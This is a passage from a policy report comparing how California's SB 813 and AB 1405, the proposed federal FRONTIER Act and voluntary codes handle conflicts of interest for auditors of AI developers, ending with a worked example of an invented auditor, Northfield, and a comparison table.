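The developer writes the plan that the auditor checks it against. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release, so audits may encourage developers to promise less. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the plan or by having someone judge whether the plan is good enough, and the FRONTIER Act would do both.

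### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a status that auditors can apply for, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register.

The first law, California's SB 813 (reproduced in full by GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to draw up criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law sets no safety outcomes for IVOs to check, and it states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

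An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. In deciding who qualifies, the agency must consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The law mentions "operational or management dependence" on that company as a problem, but covers financial dependence only through a general requirement that financial relationships not affect the auditor's judgement. The agency can develop stricter criteria. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in these rules too.

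Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes relevant to its independence, but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any company. An IVO can lose its designation for breaking the rules or for having a conflict of interest that impairs its independence.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore get much less protection from lawsuits than under Ball's proposal. This gives them less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier at all.

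AB 1405 is stricter. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, under which nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. The law bars several ties:

- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one by itself.
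- It can't audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client until the audit is over.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in the matters under audit.

An earlier draft of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this restriction. The law forbids auditors from negotiating a job with the client during the audit, but they can apply for one as soon as it ends. An auditor may therefore still write a favourable report in the hope of a later job offer.

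A licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if it follows its profession's own standards, which also cover independence. The state accountancy board investigates complaints. But legislators wrote the 12-month rule with AI companies in mind, and it won't apply directly to the large accounting firms that are likely to enter this market.

AB 1405's public register will list auditors and the standards they claim to use, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish their reports, which go to the client. A developer that volunteers for an audit could therefore shop for the most favorable report, as bond issuers shop for ratings. The law does require auditors to state what they couldn't examine and where the client's evidence had gaps, which would help anyone who obtained the report. It also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state.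 An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a warning and a chance to correct the violation, and the state can refer it to the attorney general.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An outsider who only tests what a model can do is probably not conducting such an audit, so the independence rules may not apply to the kind of testing METR or Apollo Research does.

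Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a register and a set of conflict-of-interest rules. Until then, developers can avoid the rules by declining to be audited.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act with members of both parties on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day and, as of September, lists no vote. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors want one national standard for auditing instead of separate state rules. If passed on those terms, the bill might displace the Illinois audits.

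The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets separate requirements for two sizes of developer. A "large" developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. Illinois law has a similar requirement but considers only revenue, so a start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

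The conflict rules resemble those in Illinois. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts in its report. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million for each day.

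A "very large" developer, one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would address the main weakness of compliance audits by judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Unless the developer and the IVO discussed a draft informally, the developer could not persuade the IVO to soften an unfavorable report before officials saw it.

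The government could also settle disputes over redactions. If an official thought a developer had removed too much from the public version, the department could read the full report and decide within 30 days. Outsiders have had no such help with METR's redacted findings about Anthropic, so they have to trust either METR or Anthropic.

The department could license an IVO only if it found the IVO independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", a broader condition than independence from the company under review. Read strictly, this would exclude an organisation that evaluates one developer and sells services to another. But IVOs would get their assessment work from AI companies, so the department would have to decide how much of that income is compatible with independence. The bill would require the department to write detailed conflict-of-interest regulations within 180 days.

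The IVO would also have to make a very uncertain judgement. The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 20%, the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. An IVO that wanted to keep its client could lower its estimate of the risk or raise its estimate of the benefits, and it would be hard to prove either estimate wrong.

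The bill has some protection against this. The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer hadn't acted on its advice. A government office would report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs are.

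On the other hand, victims of a disaster could almost never sue the IVO that approved the model. They could sue only over deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack by an approved model could not sue the IVO at all. Congress did the opposite with credit rating agencies after the 2008 crisis, when it removed some of their protection from lawsuits. The practical argument for immunity is that one successful claim could bankrupt any small evaluator, and few would accept the work on those terms. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful, and leaves the department's supervision as the main safeguard.

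### Voluntary commitments and professional standards

The European Union comes closer than Illinois to asking for outside tests of models. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions, including for developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer appoints the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, so the Code is consistent with the evaluators' statement that no law requires outside evaluation.

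The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is another voluntary agreement that provides for an external auditor. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would violate the accord without breaking the law. The November agreements that OpenAI linked to the accord cover models, training and monitors, so they are closer to evaluations than to a company-wide compliance audit.

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including disclosure of conflicts. It also gives guidance on evaluation time. Conflict rules alone don't prevent a developer from weakening an unbiased evaluator's work by allowing too few days for it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that time matters when they had more messages than they could read.

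*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, would go beyond disclosure. It discusses registers of auditors' conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell. It also notes a trade-off, since stricter exclusions leave fewer eligible experts.

Rules that exclude developers' former employees could quickly shrink the pool of qualified auditors. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people in the world can competently test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and 24 of them have worked for one of four leading developers in the past year, six at each. A rule that excluded all 24 would leave 16 people to test every developer's models. A rule that excluded people only from auditing their own former employer, as AB 1405's 12-month rule does, would leave 34 for each developer. But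 someone who has just left one developer may be too harsh on its rivals, or may own shares that rise when a rival does badly. Registers of conflicts would let a client or regulator exclude only the few people with such interests.

### One auditor under each set of rules

Suppose Northfield Assurance audits the developer Orrin AI, both invented companies, for a fixed fee of $2 million. Northfield also has a $5 million contract to help Orrin's business customers install Orrin's models. One member of the audit team worked at Orrin until eight months ago and ran the safety tests that Northfield is now checking. If all the texts applied, they would treat these three ties as follows.

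| | $2 million audit fee | $5 million side contract | Former employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| California AB 1405 | Allowed | Probably barred | Barred for four more months |
| California SB 813 | Allowed at market rates | Depends on criteria due by 2028 | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed, but the report must disclose any conflict |
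| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Probably allowed | Probably barred, subject to regulations | Depends on regulations |

The fee would be a problem only if it depended on the outcome. A $500,000 bonus for a clean report would break Illinois's rules and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits, and would disqualify Northfield as an IVO in California. It would almost certainly also break AB 1405's general rule on independence.

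The side contract is the most important case because it resembles Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bar a "financial interest" in the other party. Northfield would clearly have one if it owned shares in Orrin, but a contract to serve Orrin's customers might not count, especially if the customers pay the bill. AB 1405 explicitly covers business relationships, and an outsider could reasonably expect a contract worth two and a half times the audit fee to affect Northfield's judgement. Northfield could still dispute this, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that a company's accountants can't sell to it. If Northfield had also designed Orrin's safety tests, AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work would almost certainly apply.

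Only AB 1405 has a definite rule about the former employee, and Northfield could comply by moving her to another project or waiting four months. The rule wouldn't apply directly if Northfield were a licensed accounting firm. The Illinois restrictions that Latham & Watkins describe concern money, so they probably wouldn't exclude her unless she had kept a financial interest in Orrin.

Northfield could end the side contract, replace the former employee and still depend heavily on Orrin. If Northfield's total revenue were $4 million, Orrin's audit fee would make up half of it, and Orrin could hire another auditor the following year. Neither California law nor the FRONTIER Act limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, although regulators could add a limit when they write the rules.
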